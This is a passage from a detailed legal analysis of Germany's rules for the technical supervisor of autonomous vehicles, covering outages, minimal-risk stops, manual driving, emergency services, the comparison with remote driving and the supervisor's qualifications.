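The law is less clear about very short outages. The keeper must prove that deactivation and release are guaranteed in the operating area "zu jeder Zeit" (at any time; § 8(1) no. 2 AFGBV), and the approval depends on that guarantee. Bitkom objects that the phrase leaves open whether brief gaps count, for example when a vehicle loses one mobile network and switches to another. It says such gaps occur regularly, do not endanger safe operation and cannot be ruled out completely even with a robust system. It fears that a strict authority could suspend or revoke an approval over a temporary network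 failure.

It proposes defining "at any time" in § 8(1) no. 2 AFGBV and § 1e StVG. The keeper would meet this requirement by guaranteeing continuous capability and suitable redundancy and fallback mechanisms. The May 2026 amendment did not adopt this proposal, and the phrase remains undefined.

The ministry's draft of February 2022 required the keeper only to declare that deactivation and release were guaranteed, and required the authority to determine that the supervisor could intervene at all times. The Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2022), recommendations by three of the chamber's committees, called such an official finding unrealistic because nobody could vouch in advance for a vehicle's operation on the road. The committees proposed deleting the finding and requiring the keeper to supply proof instead of a declaration, with the words "zu jeder Zeit" ("at all times") added.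 The ordinance follows this proposal, so the keeper has to prove something that the committees thought no official could establish.

The committees also had a sentence added to § 9(2) under which the authority disregards unforeseeable circumstances when it judges whether an area is suitable. They considered this acceptable because the vehicle would enter the minimal-risk condition in such a case. Strictly, the sentence covers neither the keeper's proof nor the revocation of an approval, but its reasoning fits short network gaps well. § 1e(2) no. 10 supports this view because it prescribes what a vehicle must do when the link breaks, so it would make little sense to withdraw the approval over every break.

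Bitkom's definition would remove that threat, but No. 10 would still not specify how long a gap must last before the link has "broken off". At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers about 28 metres during a two-second switch between networks. If those two seconds count as a break, the vehicle has to stop each time, and the supervisor has to deal with the stop under § 14(3) AFGBV. A maximum tolerable gap, perhaps depending on speed, would settle this better than the word "suitable".

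### What must happen before the vehicle moves again

While the vehicle is in the minimal-risk condition, § 14(3) AFGBV requires the supervisor to find out what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary before ending it. The supervisor must also document the result. The provision does not set a form or a minimum depth for the investigation.

The ordinance also makes no exception for harmless stops. The shuttle behind the parked van is in the minimal-risk condition, so the supervisor has to investigate and document that stop too. This should take seconds, because the request already shows the obstacle. A longer inquiry would conflict with the act, which takes precedence over the ordinance and requires the supervisor to release the manoeuvre as soon as the conditions for it are met.

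What follows depends on the cause:

| Why the vehicle stopped | What has to happen, besides the record |
|---|---|
| A van blocks the lane | The supervisor releases a manoeuvre |
| A passenger pressed the stop button | The supervisor speaks to the passengers, finds out why, and restarts the vehicle if nothing is wrong |
| The radio link failed and has returned | The supervisor rules out tampering and a defect, then restarts the vehicle |
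| The vehicle reached the edge of its operating area | A driver takes over for any journey beyond it |
| A part of the vehicle is defective | A person drives it manually until someone has repaired the defect |

After a defect, the third sentence of § 14(3) requires the technical supervisor to drive the vehicle manually until the defect that caused the stop is permanently repaired. According to the memorandum of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, the rule is meant to keep defective vehicles with an autonomous driving function out of traffic. The memorandum is clearer than the ordinance that repair and manual driving are alternatives, so nobody needs to drive the vehicle by hand if a mechanic can fix it where it stands.

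The ordinance does not define a lasting repair. Restarting a computer may clear an error message, but the error may soon return if nobody knows what caused it. A software fault may need an update, and changes to an approved vehicle require the KBA's approval before use (§ 4(5) AFGBV). Bitkom warns of long standstills if every update counts as such a change, and proposes grading updates by their relevance to the approval.

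### Manual driving and the six-metre limit

In manual operation, a person drives the vehicle in the ordinary sense. Annex 1 no. 4 requires every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have controls for this, and it permits two arrangements:

- Above walking pace, the driver must sit in the vehicle, in a seat that meets the applicable rules.
- At walking pace or below, the driver may stand outside and use a remote control, but no more than 6 metres away in a straight line. The manufacturer must enforce this distance by technical means.

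The supervisor therefore cannot take over a defective vehicle from the control room, so someone with a driving licence of the right class has to travel to it. The six-metre limit also shows that the drafters did not treat the supervisor as a remote driver.

The technical supervisor can stay at the desk while a colleague drives a vehicle manually. Read literally, § 14(3) would require the supervisor to go in person, leaving the other vehicles without a supervisor unless the keeper had a second one. The ordinance as a whole does not support such a strict reading, because § 14(2) expressly covers assistants who take on manual drives and § 13(2) covers other staff whom the keeper uses for them. The control room can be in another city, but whenever the vehicles are running, the keeper must have someone within reach of the operating area to recover them.

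Annex 1 no. 14.2 covers manual driving beyond the operating area. The vehicle stops at the boundary and prompts the driver more and more strongly to take over, for example with louder tones or stronger vibrations. If the vehicle is blocking traffic, the prompt must include a notice of this. The handover works only if a driver is on board or waiting at the boundary.

### A sensor failure on a city street

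Suppose a shuttle without a steering wheel is travelling at 30 km/h with six passengers, some of them standing, when its main forward-facing sensor fails. Because the shuttle needs that sensor to drive safely, the failure is an impairment and must lead to the minimal-risk condition. Heavy rain alone would not necessarily stop the shuttle, because Annex 1 no. 8 requires the vehicle to compensate when weather weakens its sensors, for instance by slowing down.

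The shuttle brakes, normally at no more than 2.4 metres per second squared, the ordinance's limit with standing passengers. At that rate it needs about 14.5 metres and 3.5 seconds to stop. After a defect, the vehicle must reach the minimal-risk condition with its emergency driving function (*Notfahrfunktion*, Annex 1 no. 3), which permits only walking pace with the hazard lights on. If its remaining sensors are good enough, the shuttle can drive to an empty loading bay 25 metres ahead instead of stopping where it is, which takes 18 seconds at 5 km/h.

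Meanwhile the control room receives the fault report. The supervisor checks the hazard lights and the surroundings, asks whether anyone has fallen, and lets the passengers out on the pavement side. The supervisor then sees from the monitoring data that the sensor has stopped transmitting, and it does not respond to a test command. The stop was therefore necessary, and the supervisor documents this.

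The supervisor may not restart a shuttle that has stopped because a sensor failed, even if the terminus is only 400 metres away and the other sensors would probably suffice. The case would be less clear if the sensor turned out to be working. The stop would have been unnecessary, which suggests that the supervisor could end it, but a monitoring system that reports a working sensor as failed is arguably defective itself.

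A colleague arrives with the remote control after 20 minutes, from the depot 3 kilometres away. Walking the shuttle back at 5 km/h would take 36 minutes and hold up the cars behind it. More likely, the colleague leaves it in the bay and waits for a tow truck. If the manufacturer had fitted a driver's seat, the colleague could drive the shuttle back at normal speed in about ten minutes. For the keeper, the seat may be worth the space it takes up.

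The shuttle can return to service once the workshop has replaced the sensor. Its passengers need another way to finish their journey long before then, and the supervisor spends part of the time until the shuttle's return on that one vehicle.

### Removing a vehicle that endangers traffic

If a vehicle's minimal-risk condition endangers the safety and smooth flow of traffic, the fourth sentence of § 14(3) requires the vehicle to be removed from the road ("aus dem Straßenraum") immediately, regardless of the rules on investigation and manual driving. This applies, for example, if the loading bay is full and the shuttle stops across a tram track. The investigation then takes place after the removal instead of before it, using the stored driving data.

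The ministry's memorandum does not explain this sentence, but its purpose is fairly plain. Without it, a supervisor who followed the rules would have to leave the shuttle on the track until they had finished the investigation. The sentence does not specify who must arrange the removal. Since it appears among the requirements for the supervisor, the supervisor presumably has to arrange it, while the keeper has to provide the tow truck or the driver.

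Bitkom objects that a broken-down vehicle does not have to leave the road space immediately to be safe, and that moving it can cause avoidable logistical effort. It proposes following the rules for conventional vehicles, which require only that the vehicle be parked properly and safely, at the roadside if necessary.

The objection to the required destination is stronger than the objection to the timing. A shuttle standing safely in a loading bay does not endanger traffic, so there is no duty to remove it. A shuttle on a tram track has to move quickly whatever the rules are, and "unverzüglich" in German law means without culpable delay, which allows time for a tow truck to arrive. But once a colleague has steered the shuttle from the track into a parking space round the corner, the danger is over. It is hard to see why it should still have to leave the road space. A vehicle parked there with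 its driving function switched off also satisfies the ministry's aim of keeping defective vehicles from operating in traffic. The wording could require removal to a place where the vehicle no longer endangers anyone.

Annex 2 lists data useful for the later investigation, including error codes with the software version, speed and acceleration, supply voltage, the delay and bandwidth of the connection, and commands from outside with their source and time of transmission. These could show, for example, whether a power failure had disabled the sensor or whether the link had failed first. Yet § 15(2) allows only the KBA and the competent authority to collect, store and use the stored data, and only to check compliance with the approval. Applied strictly, this would keep the supervisor from the data that § 14(3) requires them to use. The more specific duty in § 14(3) should prevail, because the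 supervisor could not otherwise fulfil it, but the ordinance should state this explicitly.

Bitkom notes that a driverless vehicle has no safety driver who could describe how an accident happened. It proposes requiring a short recording, triggered only by an accident or a comparable event, for use in reconstructing the event.

### Police and fire services

The supervisor's statutory duties do not mention the police or the fire service. A supervisor who sees an injured passenger on the screen must call an ambulance as one of the "necessary safety measures" under § 1f(2) no. 4. The law is much less helpful to a fire crew that arrives at a crashed shuttle and needs to know whether it might drive off.

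§ 1e(2) no. 8 gives the power of deactivation to the supervisor and the occupants, but not to a firefighter standing outside. Annex 1 no. 7.2.2(c) partly fills this gap. It lists, as a possible measure in the manufacturer's safety concept, technical means for emergency crews to shut down the autonomous functions safely and recognisably after an accident. The vehicle must then be unable to move by itself and can only be operated manually through its own controls. Emergency crews must also have continuous access to instructions for the shutdown. The annex does not specify who sends the instructions to several hundred fire stations, or whether the shutdown switch should be in the same place on every model.

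The vehicle must recognise emergency vehicles, respond with suitable manoeuvres and take account of police officers' signals (Annex 1 nos. 1.2 and 1.3). Because vehicles still handle hand signals poorly, an officer may need to speak to the supervisor directly, for instance to have a shuttle moved out of a fire engine's way. The officer could use the loudspeaker and microphone that the ministry expects for contact with other road users, but the ordinance sets no response time and does not regulate whether the supervisor must follow an instruction given this way.

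Bitkom criticises the lack of concrete rules on how emergency crews at the scene should deal with the vehicle or its supervisor, often when danger is imminent. It calls for effective real-time communication and suggests California's protocol for contact with emergency services as a model. The request is more persuasive because the industry seldom asks for more regulation in this field. An operator can install an intercom on its own initiative, but fire crews need one procedure that works for every operator's vehicles.

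## Why the law chose supervision and not remote driving

A remote driver uses a wheel and pedals to control the vehicle in real time, while a technical supervisor authorises a manoeuvre and the vehicle then works out the details, chooses its speed and steers. The two workplaces can look much alike, since in both someone sits in front of screens with a radio link to a vehicle several kilometres away.

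If a remote driver does nothing for ten seconds at 50 km/h, the vehicle travels about 139 metres with nobody steering it, unless a safety function stops it first. A supervised vehicle would keep driving itself during that time, or stay where it is if it was waiting for the supervisor's approval.

### How the provisions separate the two roles

§ 1d(1) StVG (Gesetze im Internet) defines a vehicle with an autonomous driving function as one that can perform the driving task independently in its operating area "ohne eine fahrzeugführende Person" (without a driver). A remote driver is still a driver, so a vehicle that depends on one falls outside the definition. § 1e(2) no. 1 also requires the equipment to handle the driving task without a driver intervening in the controls and without permanent monitoring. Even when the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre, the equipment must carry it out itself (§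 1e(3) no. 2).

None of these provisions expressly forbids the supervisor from steering. They set requirements for the vehicle, and a vehicle could in theory meet all of them and still be steered by joystick from a control room. The AFGBV prevents this with its six-metre limit on driving from outside the vehicle. The ministry and the Bundesrat could relax that limit by ordinance, but only parliament could let a vehicle that needs a remote driver count as autonomous.

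The drafters also ruled out remote control for test vehicles. During testing, it must be possible to override the driving function, not just switch it off. According to the Bundestag memorandum, this override must be available on site and may not be done remotely. The drafters gave no reason, but this rule is the closest they came to rejecting remote driving outright.

### Where the reasons come from

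The Bundestag memorandum does not compare supervision with remote driving. The government listed no options under "Alternatives", saying that no international rules on the use of autonomous vehicles existed yet and that waiting for them would endanger Germany's leading position. The Bundestag committee report explains the amendments of May 2021 but also gives no reason for preferring supervision.

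The committee heard eight experts on 3 May 2021. According to the transcript, Deutscher Bundestag's *Redigiertes Wortprotokoll der 111. Sitzung* (2021), seven of them answered questions in the first round, and none suggested a remote driver as an alternative. Parliament's reasons for choosing supervision have to be pieced together from remarks on other points.

| Possible reason | Who raised it, and in what context |
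|---|---|
| The Vienna Convention | The drafters, as the reason for creating the role |
| A vehicle that is safe without help | The drafters, as a requirement for the vehicle |
| Loss of the radio link | The drafters, as a reason to stop the vehicle; an expert at the hearing, as a weakness of the bill |
| Delay on the radio link | Mainly people concerned with remote driving; the drafters mentioned it only as data to store |
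| Freedom from a driver's duties | The drafters, as a consequence of having no driver |
| One person for several vehicles | The drafters, as a possibility; experts at the hearing, as an economic advantage |

### The driver required by the Vienna Convention

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that harmonises traffic rules among its member states, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver (Article 8). The German government therefore had to explain how a driverless shuttle could comply. According to the Bundestag memorandum, compatibility with the international rules required a responsible person, the technical supervisor, who could deactivate the vehicle or approve manoeuvres from outside in individual cases.

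The drafters relied on a resolution of 20 September 2018 by the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, a working party of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. They understood it to mean that driving at Levels 4 and 5 is compatible with the convention, and with the older Geneva Convention of 1949, if a person inside or outside the vehicle, at any distance, can deactivate the system, and if the system and its users meet the resolution's other recommendations. The drafters reasoned that the driver of an ordinary car ensures that it stops when necessary, and that the supervisor's power to deactivate the vehicle replaces this safeguard.

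The convention explains why a human must be able to deactivate the vehicle, but not why that human may not steer. A remote driver who can brake at any moment would meet such a requirement at least as well. The convention does not explain the power of release either, because the drafters described the resolution as requiring deactivation at a minimum. They justified release by the initial limits of the technology.

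The legal basis was also fairly weak, because a resolution can guide the interpretation of a treaty but cannot amend it. It became stronger in July 2022, when Article 34bis of the convention came into force. Under that article, an automated system satisfies the requirement for a driver if it complies with national technical rules and with national law on its operation. Germany therefore has more freedom under the convention to redesign the supervisor's role than it seemed to have in 2021, and the case for keeping the role depends more on its practical merits.

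### A vehicle that is safe without help

According to the Bundestag memorandum, the vehicle must be able to handle its route, including the weather and the hours of operation, without relying on the technical supervisor to intervene. The operating area must exclude places where the vehicle cannot follow the traffic rules, so the government chose to restrict where the vehicle operates rather than have a human drive it remotely where its abilities fall short.

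The best explanation for the choice of supervision seems to be that the 2021 act deals with vehicles that drive themselves and need a person only for exceptions, whereas remote driving is a way of operating vehicles that cannot drive themselves. The drafters, however, presented supervision as a technical requirement and not as an argument against remote driving.

At the hearing, Peter Liggesmeyer, who headed the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, supported this combination of a defined area and a supervisor. He calls it an island of reduced complexity in the Deutscher Bundestag transcript. He said developers have to balance safety, availability and performance, and that in unrestricted city traffic one of the three would suffer so badly that people would reject the system, because the vehicle would be unsafe, stop constantly or drive extremely slowly. He considered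 the balance achievable with the technology of 2021 if both the defined area and the supervisor were in place.

Having no driver also offered a legal advantage under EU law. Regulation (EU) 2018/858 on the approval of motor vehicles contains requirements for the driver's seat, the steering and the field of view, so it presupposes a driver. The government argued in the memorandum that a shuttle built without any provision for human driving was legally different from the vehicles in that regulation, and more like a robot, so Germany could approve it under national law until EU rules arrived. This argument would have been harder to make for a shuttle with a remote driver, because a human would still have been driving it. The drafters did not make that comparison, so EU law can only be a supporting reason for the choice of supervision.

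### Delay and loss of the radio link

Delay is a common objection to remote driving. The vehicle keeps moving while the camera image travels to the remote driver's screen and the steering command travels back. Germany's later ordinance on remote driving, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), limits the two delays to 0.2 seconds in total unless the keeper takes additional measures.

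At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 2.78 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the total delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the ordinance requires the station to calculate and display a lower speed at which the vehicle travels no further during the delay than before:

adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ total delay in seconds

For 50 km/h the result is 40 km/h. At a delay of 0.4 seconds the formula would give 25 km/h.

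A delay of this size hardly matters to a supervisor, who needs several seconds to assess a scene and usually deals with a stationary vehicle. The delay is therefore a good argument for supervision, but the government did not use it. The Bundestag memorandum lists transmission latency among the data the keeper must store, so that the authorities can identify conditions in which critical events are more frequent. The 2025 ordinance also shows that delay need not rule out remote driving and may only make it slower.

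The drafters wanted redundant connections, so that the vehicle would stay connected to the supervisor if one radio link failed. If every connection fails, the vehicle can reliably reach the minimal-risk condition only if it can control itself without help, which again supports the requirement that it be safe on its own.

According to the Deutscher Bundestag transcript, Katharina Seifert, who headed the Institute of Transportation Systems at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), told the committee that no reliable radio interface existed yet and that an attacker could interrupt a connection even while the network was available. She was criticising the bill, which also depends on a radio link for supervision. But her objection applies more strongly to remote driving, because a remotely driven vehicle has no driver when the connection fails.

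About two weeks later, according to the Bundestag committee report, the governing parties changed the requirement from "sufficiently secure" radio connections to connections that are sufficiently stable and protected against unauthorised access. The new wording covers both of her concerns but leaves the manufacturer to find a connection that meets the standard.

Members also asked about hacking, and Andreas Wagner of the Left Party feared that terrorists could use hijacked vehicles as weapons without risking their own lives. The lawyer Stefan Hessel distinguished between taking over a vehicle, deceiving its sensors (for instance with altered traffic signs) and using its computers to attack other systems. Only the first matters much for the choice between supervision and remote driving. An attacker who breaks into a link that carries steering commands can steer the vehicle, while one who breaks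 into a supervisor's link can send false releases, but the vehicle still plans its own movements and has to avoid collisions. Hessel did not make this comparison, and it holds only if the attacker cannot get from the link into the driving system itself.

### Freedom from a driver's duties

German law gives drivers duties beyond driving itself. The Bundestag memorandum lists rules on tyres, seat belts, loads, the carriage of passengers, and securing a vehicle that has broken down or that someone might use without permission. The drafters saw no sign that a vehicle could check, for example, whether its passengers had fastened their seat belts. They therefore divided the duties between the vehicle, which must conform to the rules on driving, and its keeper, who must arrange for the rest. The keeper can assign these to the passengers, the supervisor or a third party, or check compliance in person.

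A supervisor may therefore have to remind passengers to fasten their seat belts, but only if the keeper has assigned this task. The role itself does not include it, which makes the job easier to define and to combine with supervising other vehicles. In the memorandum, however, this division of duties is a consequence of the absence of a driver, not a reason for it.

Marion Jungbluth of the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) thought the division went too far. In the Deutscher Bundestag transcript, she objected that the supervisor, as the person closest to the driving, is not liable under the Road Traffic Act as a driver would be. She called this a break with the act's system of liability. Parliament did give up that liability by not treating the supervisor as a driver, but it does not follow that the supervisor should have been allowed to drive the vehicle remotely.

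### One person for several vehicles

The drafters did not want to rule out one supervisor being responsible for several vehicles, provided the supervisor can fulfil the duties in each case. The Bundestag memorandum contains nothing more on this point, which it treats as a permission rather than an aim. The idea attracted far more interest at the hearing.

Barbara Lenz, a transport researcher at the DLR, expected public transport costs to fall clearly because fewer supervisors than drivers would be needed. Wagner expected hardly any savings, since somebody would still have to work in the control room. Martin Schmitz of the Association of German Transport Companies (VDV) found the bill too strict. According to the Deutscher Bundestag transcript, he said it would move the driver to a control centre to accompany a single vehicle. He wanted supervisors to be allowed to look after several vehicles.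 The memorandum already accepted this, but the bill did not mention it, which may explain his complaint.

The Social Democrat Arno Klare compared the supervisor with an air traffic controller. On 4 July 2019, the busiest day in German airspace up to then, 750 controllers handled 11,000 flights, or about 15 each. Klare wondered how many supervisors Berlin would need if a third of its 1.3 million registered cars drove themselves. At 15 cars per supervisor, the city would need nearly 29,000. The calculation is crude, because a flight is a single journey while a car may make several in a day or none, but it shows why the number of vehicles per supervisor matters so much for the economics.

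Supervision lets one person serve several moving vehicles at once, which remote driving does not. This was probably the most important advantage for operators, but it cannot be called the legislature's reason, since the drafters only left the possibility open. Parliament regulated vehicles that drive themselves and, mainly because of the Vienna Convention, added a person who can stop them. Nothing in the memorandum or the committee report suggests that it weighed up remote driving and rejected it.

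### Does specifying a manoeuvre amount to driving?

The drafters themselves made the line between supervisor and driver less clear. The Bundestag memorandum divides the supervisor's duties into those that concern driving the vehicle ("die Fahrzeugführung betreffend"), such as release and deactivation, and those that do not, such as contact with passengers. It is therefore reasonable to question whether someone with duties that concern driving is so clearly not a driver.

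An ordinary release of a manoeuvre is clearly not remote driving, because the vehicle does all the steering and braking and must reject any path that would endanger people, even one the supervisor has specified.

The act sets no minimum length for a manoeuvre, and the distinction between supervision and remote driving is harder to defend if the supervisor specifies many very short ones in succession. For example, if a shuttle is stuck in a badly marked construction site, the supervisor might guide it through by marking a new path every two metres. At walking pace, that means a new instruction roughly every one and a half seconds. The vehicle still operates its own steering, but the supervisor decides almost continuously where it goes.

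A sensible criterion would be whether the vehicle could end the manoeuvre safely if the supervisor gave no further instructions. If it could, the supervisor has authorised a manoeuvre that the vehicle carries out. If the vehicle would be in danger without the next instruction, the supervisor is in effect driving it, whatever the input device. This also fits the requirement that the equipment carry out a specified manoeuvre independently.

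### Can someone who has not been watching judge quickly?

Dix and colleagues feared that a supervisor who has not been following a scene would be slow to understand it. The main reply is that the supervisor seldom has to be quick, because the vehicle has usually stopped already and must deal with sudden events itself.

Constant monitoring would not necessarily produce better judgements either. Seifert reminded the committee of 70 years of research into human performance. People recognise objects much better than autonomous systems did in 2021, but they also grow tired and inattentive. She therefore wanted the workplace to be designed around what people can do, and pointed to shipping and aviation, which have experience of similar supervision. When a vehicle gets stuck, a supervisor has not been watching beforehand, and a remote driver would have the same difficulty unless he or she drove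 the whole journey.

The reply is weaker for mistakes that the vehicle does not detect. A vehicle that misreads a sign with high confidence sends no request, so nobody in the control room knows that anything is wrong. According to the Deutscher Bundestag transcript, Liggesmeyer told the committee that studies had shown that small changes to traffic signs could mislead recognition systems but caused people no trouble. He would have accepted systems that failed only where people fail too, but these systems also failed where people did not.

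A remote driver would probably have read such a sign correctly, but a supervisor who is not watching would not see it. Under the act, the approval of the vehicle and its operating area is meant to keep these errors rare. Passengers provide a small additional safeguard because they can stop the vehicle, but a delivery vehicle with no one on board lacks it. Parliament added the passengers' emergency stop after discussions with consumer representatives, though mainly to make passengers feel safer, according to the Bundestag committee report.

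### Does the ban on remote control leave vehicles stranded?

If a shuttle stops in an awkward place, a remote driver could perhaps move it within a minute. Under the AFGBV, a staff member may have to travel to it first, while traffic builds up behind it. This is a serious practical objection for operators with few staff and large areas to cover.

Whether remote control would help depends on why the shuttle has stopped. If the vehicle is in working order but its software cannot determine which manoeuvre is allowed, the supervisor can specify one, and the vehicle needs neither a remote driver nor help from a colleague. A remote driver cannot reach the vehicle if the radio link has failed, and may not be able to see where it is going if the cameras have failed.

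The objection is convincing for the remaining vehicles, which have a working link and good images but a driving function that has failed or cannot plan a path. A remote driver could move such a shuttle off a tram track at walking pace, which would be less dangerous than leaving it there for 20 minutes. The drafters of the AFGBV could have allowed this as a narrow exception, with a low speed limit and a maximum distance, without making supervisors drive at other times.

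### The remote-driving ordinance of 2025

Germany has had separate rules for remote driving since 1 December 2025. The Federal Ministry of Transport issued them on 16 July 2025 as the Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung (StVFernLV), which will expire at the end of November 2030. § 1(3) of the ordinance leaves §§ 1a to 1k StVG unaffected, so the ordinance adds a second role without changing that of the technical supervisor.

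| | Technical supervisor | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the vehicle | The vehicle drives itself; the supervisor releases or specifies manoeuvres and can deactivate the function | The remote driver steers it from outside |
| Vehicles per person | Several, if the supervisor can fulfil the duties for each | One at a time |
| Personal requirements | Set by § 14 AFGBV | Set by § 10 StVFernLV, with the emphasis on driving |
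| Legal status | Not a driver | Driver under the Road Traffic Act |

Under the definition in § 2(2), as printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt, remote driving means that a natural person outside a vehicle drives it ("das Führen eines Kraftfahrzeugs") within the meaning of the Road Traffic Act. The remote driver is clearly in control and therefore may not drive another vehicle at the same time (§ 12(2) no. 1).

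Remote drivers must be at least 21, work for the keeper under an employment contract and have held a licence for the relevant class of vehicle without interruption for at least three years. They must meet the physical and mental standards for drivers who carry passengers, even if the vehicle carries only parcels. They may not have more than three points in the German register of driving offences. The keeper must train them in subjects such as connection delays, video transmission faults, motion sickness caused by screens, and keeping track of the traffic situation. A driving licence alone would not show that a person can cope with the unusual conditions of remote driving.

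Under § 3(2), remote drivers count as drivers for as long as they control the vehicle or have to control it. Because of the words "have to", a remote driver who lets go of the wheel is still responsible. The law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* concludes that the provisions on a driver's liability in § 18 StVG apply to remote drivers. They also have to observe the rules on driving and rest times. The supervisor, by contrast, is responsible for decisions about the vehicle but never becomes its driver by making them.

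The ordinance makes it harder to argue that German law rejects remote driving in principle. The ministry accepts remote driving where a qualified person drives one vehicle with a good connection in an approved area, but not as a substitute for a vehicle's ability to drive itself under §§ 1d to 1l.

### A remote driver at the edge of the operating area

The government sees remote driving and autonomous driving as parts of the same development. *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2024), the ministry's draft of November 2024, opens with the transformation of the car industry and the need to make new technologies possible, and refers to the rules on autonomous driving as a step already taken. The two could be combined at the edge of an operating area, where an autonomous vehicle has to stop. A remote driver could take over and drive it to a depot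 or another operating area, so that nobody would have to wait at the boundary.

The enacted ordinance contains no special rule for such a handover, although remote drivers must be trained to take over and return control. Bitkom (2024) had included a separate section on how different driving modes interact in its comments on the draft. An operator who wants to combine these modes must now satisfy both sets of rules, which is difficult for three reasons.

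First, the vehicle needs a permit for remote driving. Under § 4(1) no. 2, it can get one only if it already has an EU type-approval or an ordinary permit under the road vehicle licensing regulations (StVZO). The list, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, does not include the KBA's national permit for autonomous driving, so a purpose-built shuttle that has only that permit does not qualify. A converted production van may well qualify.

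Second, where the autonomous function stops, a remote driver may continue only in an area that a competent authority has also approved for remote driving. The authority must revoke that approval if the keeper has the vehicle driven remotely on public roads outside the area. If the depot is two kilometres beyond the autonomous operating area, those two kilometres need separate approval for remote driving.

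The third difficulty is the AFGBV's rule that anyone driving the vehicle manually above walking pace must sit in it. § 1(1) StVFernLV does not list the AFGBV among the regulations from which remote driving may depart, so the wording favours applying the rule to remote drivers too. One could argue instead that the rule covers only manual driving with the vehicle's own controls, and that remote driving is a separate mode with a separate permit. That reading would make the handover workable. An express exception in the AFGBV would remove the doubt.

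If all the permits are in place, the change of roles could be fairly simple. The vehicle is stationary at the boundary, so the supervisor can complete the usual record of the stop and hand the vehicle over. The remote driver becomes its driver from the moment he or she has to control it. A handover at 50 km/h would be much harder, because both people would have to know exactly who was responsible at each moment.

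### Whether one person may hold both roles

The StVFernLV does not mention the technical supervisor, and nothing in §§ 1d to 1l StVG prevents a supervisor from also working as a remote driver. Someone who meets both sets of requirements may therefore hold both roles. The same person could supervise a single shuttle up to the boundary, then move to the driving station and drive it to the depot. While under remote control, the shuttle is not driving autonomously, so it does not need a supervisor.

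It is doubtful whether one person may remotely drive one vehicle while supervising another. § 12(2) no. 1 forbids a remote driver to drive a second vehicle, but a supervisor does not drive, so the prohibition does not literally apply. The greater obstacle is the supervisor's duty to be ready at any time. Someone steering a van through traffic cannot study another vehicle's camera images without neglecting the road, and if they ignore that vehicle's request, it has no effective supervisor.

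Suppose one person supervises three shuttles and one of them reaches the boundary of its operating area. If driving it remotely to the depot takes six minutes, a colleague has to supervise the other two during that time, or the keeper has to take them out of service. An operator can save on travel by employing people qualified for both supervision and remote driving, but it still needs enough of them on duty to keep the two roles separate whenever a vehicle is under remote control.

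## Who may serve as technical supervisor

A keeper cannot appoint just anyone who works in its control room. Under § 14(1) AFGBV, in the consolidated text from Gesetze im Internet, a technical supervisor must meet all of these requirements:

1. a qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering, either as a degree (one of the older German engineering diplomas, a Bachelor's or a Master's) or as a state-certified technician;
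2. successful completion of training on the vehicle in question at that vehicle's manufacturer;
3. a valid driving licence of the class that the vehicle requires;
4. reliability in carrying out the supervisor's statutory duties.

### Qualification and driving licence

A state-certified technician (staatlich geprüfter Techniker) can meet the first requirement without having been to university. Technicians earn the title by completing a further course at a technical college, normally after an apprenticeship and some work experience.

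No. 1 requires no professional experience, so a new graduate in aircraft engineering meets it. It also has no clause admitting comparable qualifications, which leaves an authority little room to accept a degree whose name is not on the list. Mechatronics, which combines mechanical and electrical engineering, is a borderline case. An authority could reasonably treat it as a degree in one of those two subjects if the coursework supports this, but a keeper would be wise to ask the authority before hiring.

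The ordinance requires only that the supervisor's class of driving licence match the vehicle, which for a car-sized vehicle means class B, the ordinary car licence. The memorandum of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr gives the examples of class D1, the minibus licence, for a vehicle that carries no more than 16 people, and class C1 for a goods vehicle between 3.5 and 7.5 tonnes. Taken literally, the first example would require a minibus licence even for a robotaxi with four seats. The U-Shift, which has interchangeable passenger and freight bodies, might require its supervisor to hold two classes.

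The ministry conceded that the supervisor does not drive, but considered it essential that he or she be qualified to handle that type of vehicle. Better reasons for requiring a licence are that the supervisor is expected under § 14(3) to take over a defective vehicle manually, and that nobody can judge whether a shuttle may cross a solid line without knowing the traffic rules. However, a licence is only modest proof of either ability, because No. 3, unlike the rule for remote drivers, sets no minimum period for holding it. A supervisor may have passed the test at 18 and hardly driven since.

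No. 3 requires a valid *Führerschein*, the licence document, while § 14(2) requires certain assistants to have a *Fahrerlaubnis*, the underlying permission to drive. During a temporary driving ban, a driver keeps the permission but has to hand in the document. A supervisor serving such a ban would therefore fail to meet no. 3 if the authority reads it strictly, though the drafters may not have considered this case.

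### The manufacturer's training

Only training at the vehicle's manufacturer counts towards no. 2. A course from a college or from a testing organisation such as TÜV or DEKRA can prepare someone for the role, but it cannot replace the manufacturer's training. A supervisor who switches to another make of shuttle needs new training, and an operator with three makes in its fleet has to send its supervisors on three courses.

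It may be unclear who the manufacturer is when one company builds the van and another supplies the driving system. The manufacturer applies for the operating permit (§ 3(1) AFGBV), so it makes sense to treat the company that obtained the permit as the manufacturer. That company also had to submit the operating manual that the training will presumably be based on.

The ordinance does not prescribe the length or content of the course. The only official indication is a cost estimate in the memorandum of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, based on interviews with potential keepers in public transport. They expected to train ten employees in each operating area, for about 480 minutes at the start and three hours a year after that. By this estimate, initial training on the vehicle would take one working day, compared with at least three years for a Bachelor's degree in engineering.

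The estimate also suggests that the ministry had a different kind of employee in mind. It put the one-off staff cost of the initial training at about €206,000. The memorandum does not show the multiplication, but the total fits 80 operating areas at €32.20 an hour:

80 areas × 10 employees × 8 hours × €32.20 = €206,080

In the memorandum's wage table, €32.20 is the rate for staff with medium qualifications, and the rate for highly qualified staff is €56.40. At the higher rate, the same training would cost about €361,000. The ministry seems to have based its estimate on people closer to today's control-room staff than to the engineers its own § 14(1) requires.

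The yearly refresher included in the estimate never became mandatory for the supervisor. Assistants must attend training every year and pass a practical test with simulated faults, but the supervisor in charge of them needs to complete only one course, however often the software changes afterwards. A careful vehicle keeper will send the supervisor to yearly training as well.

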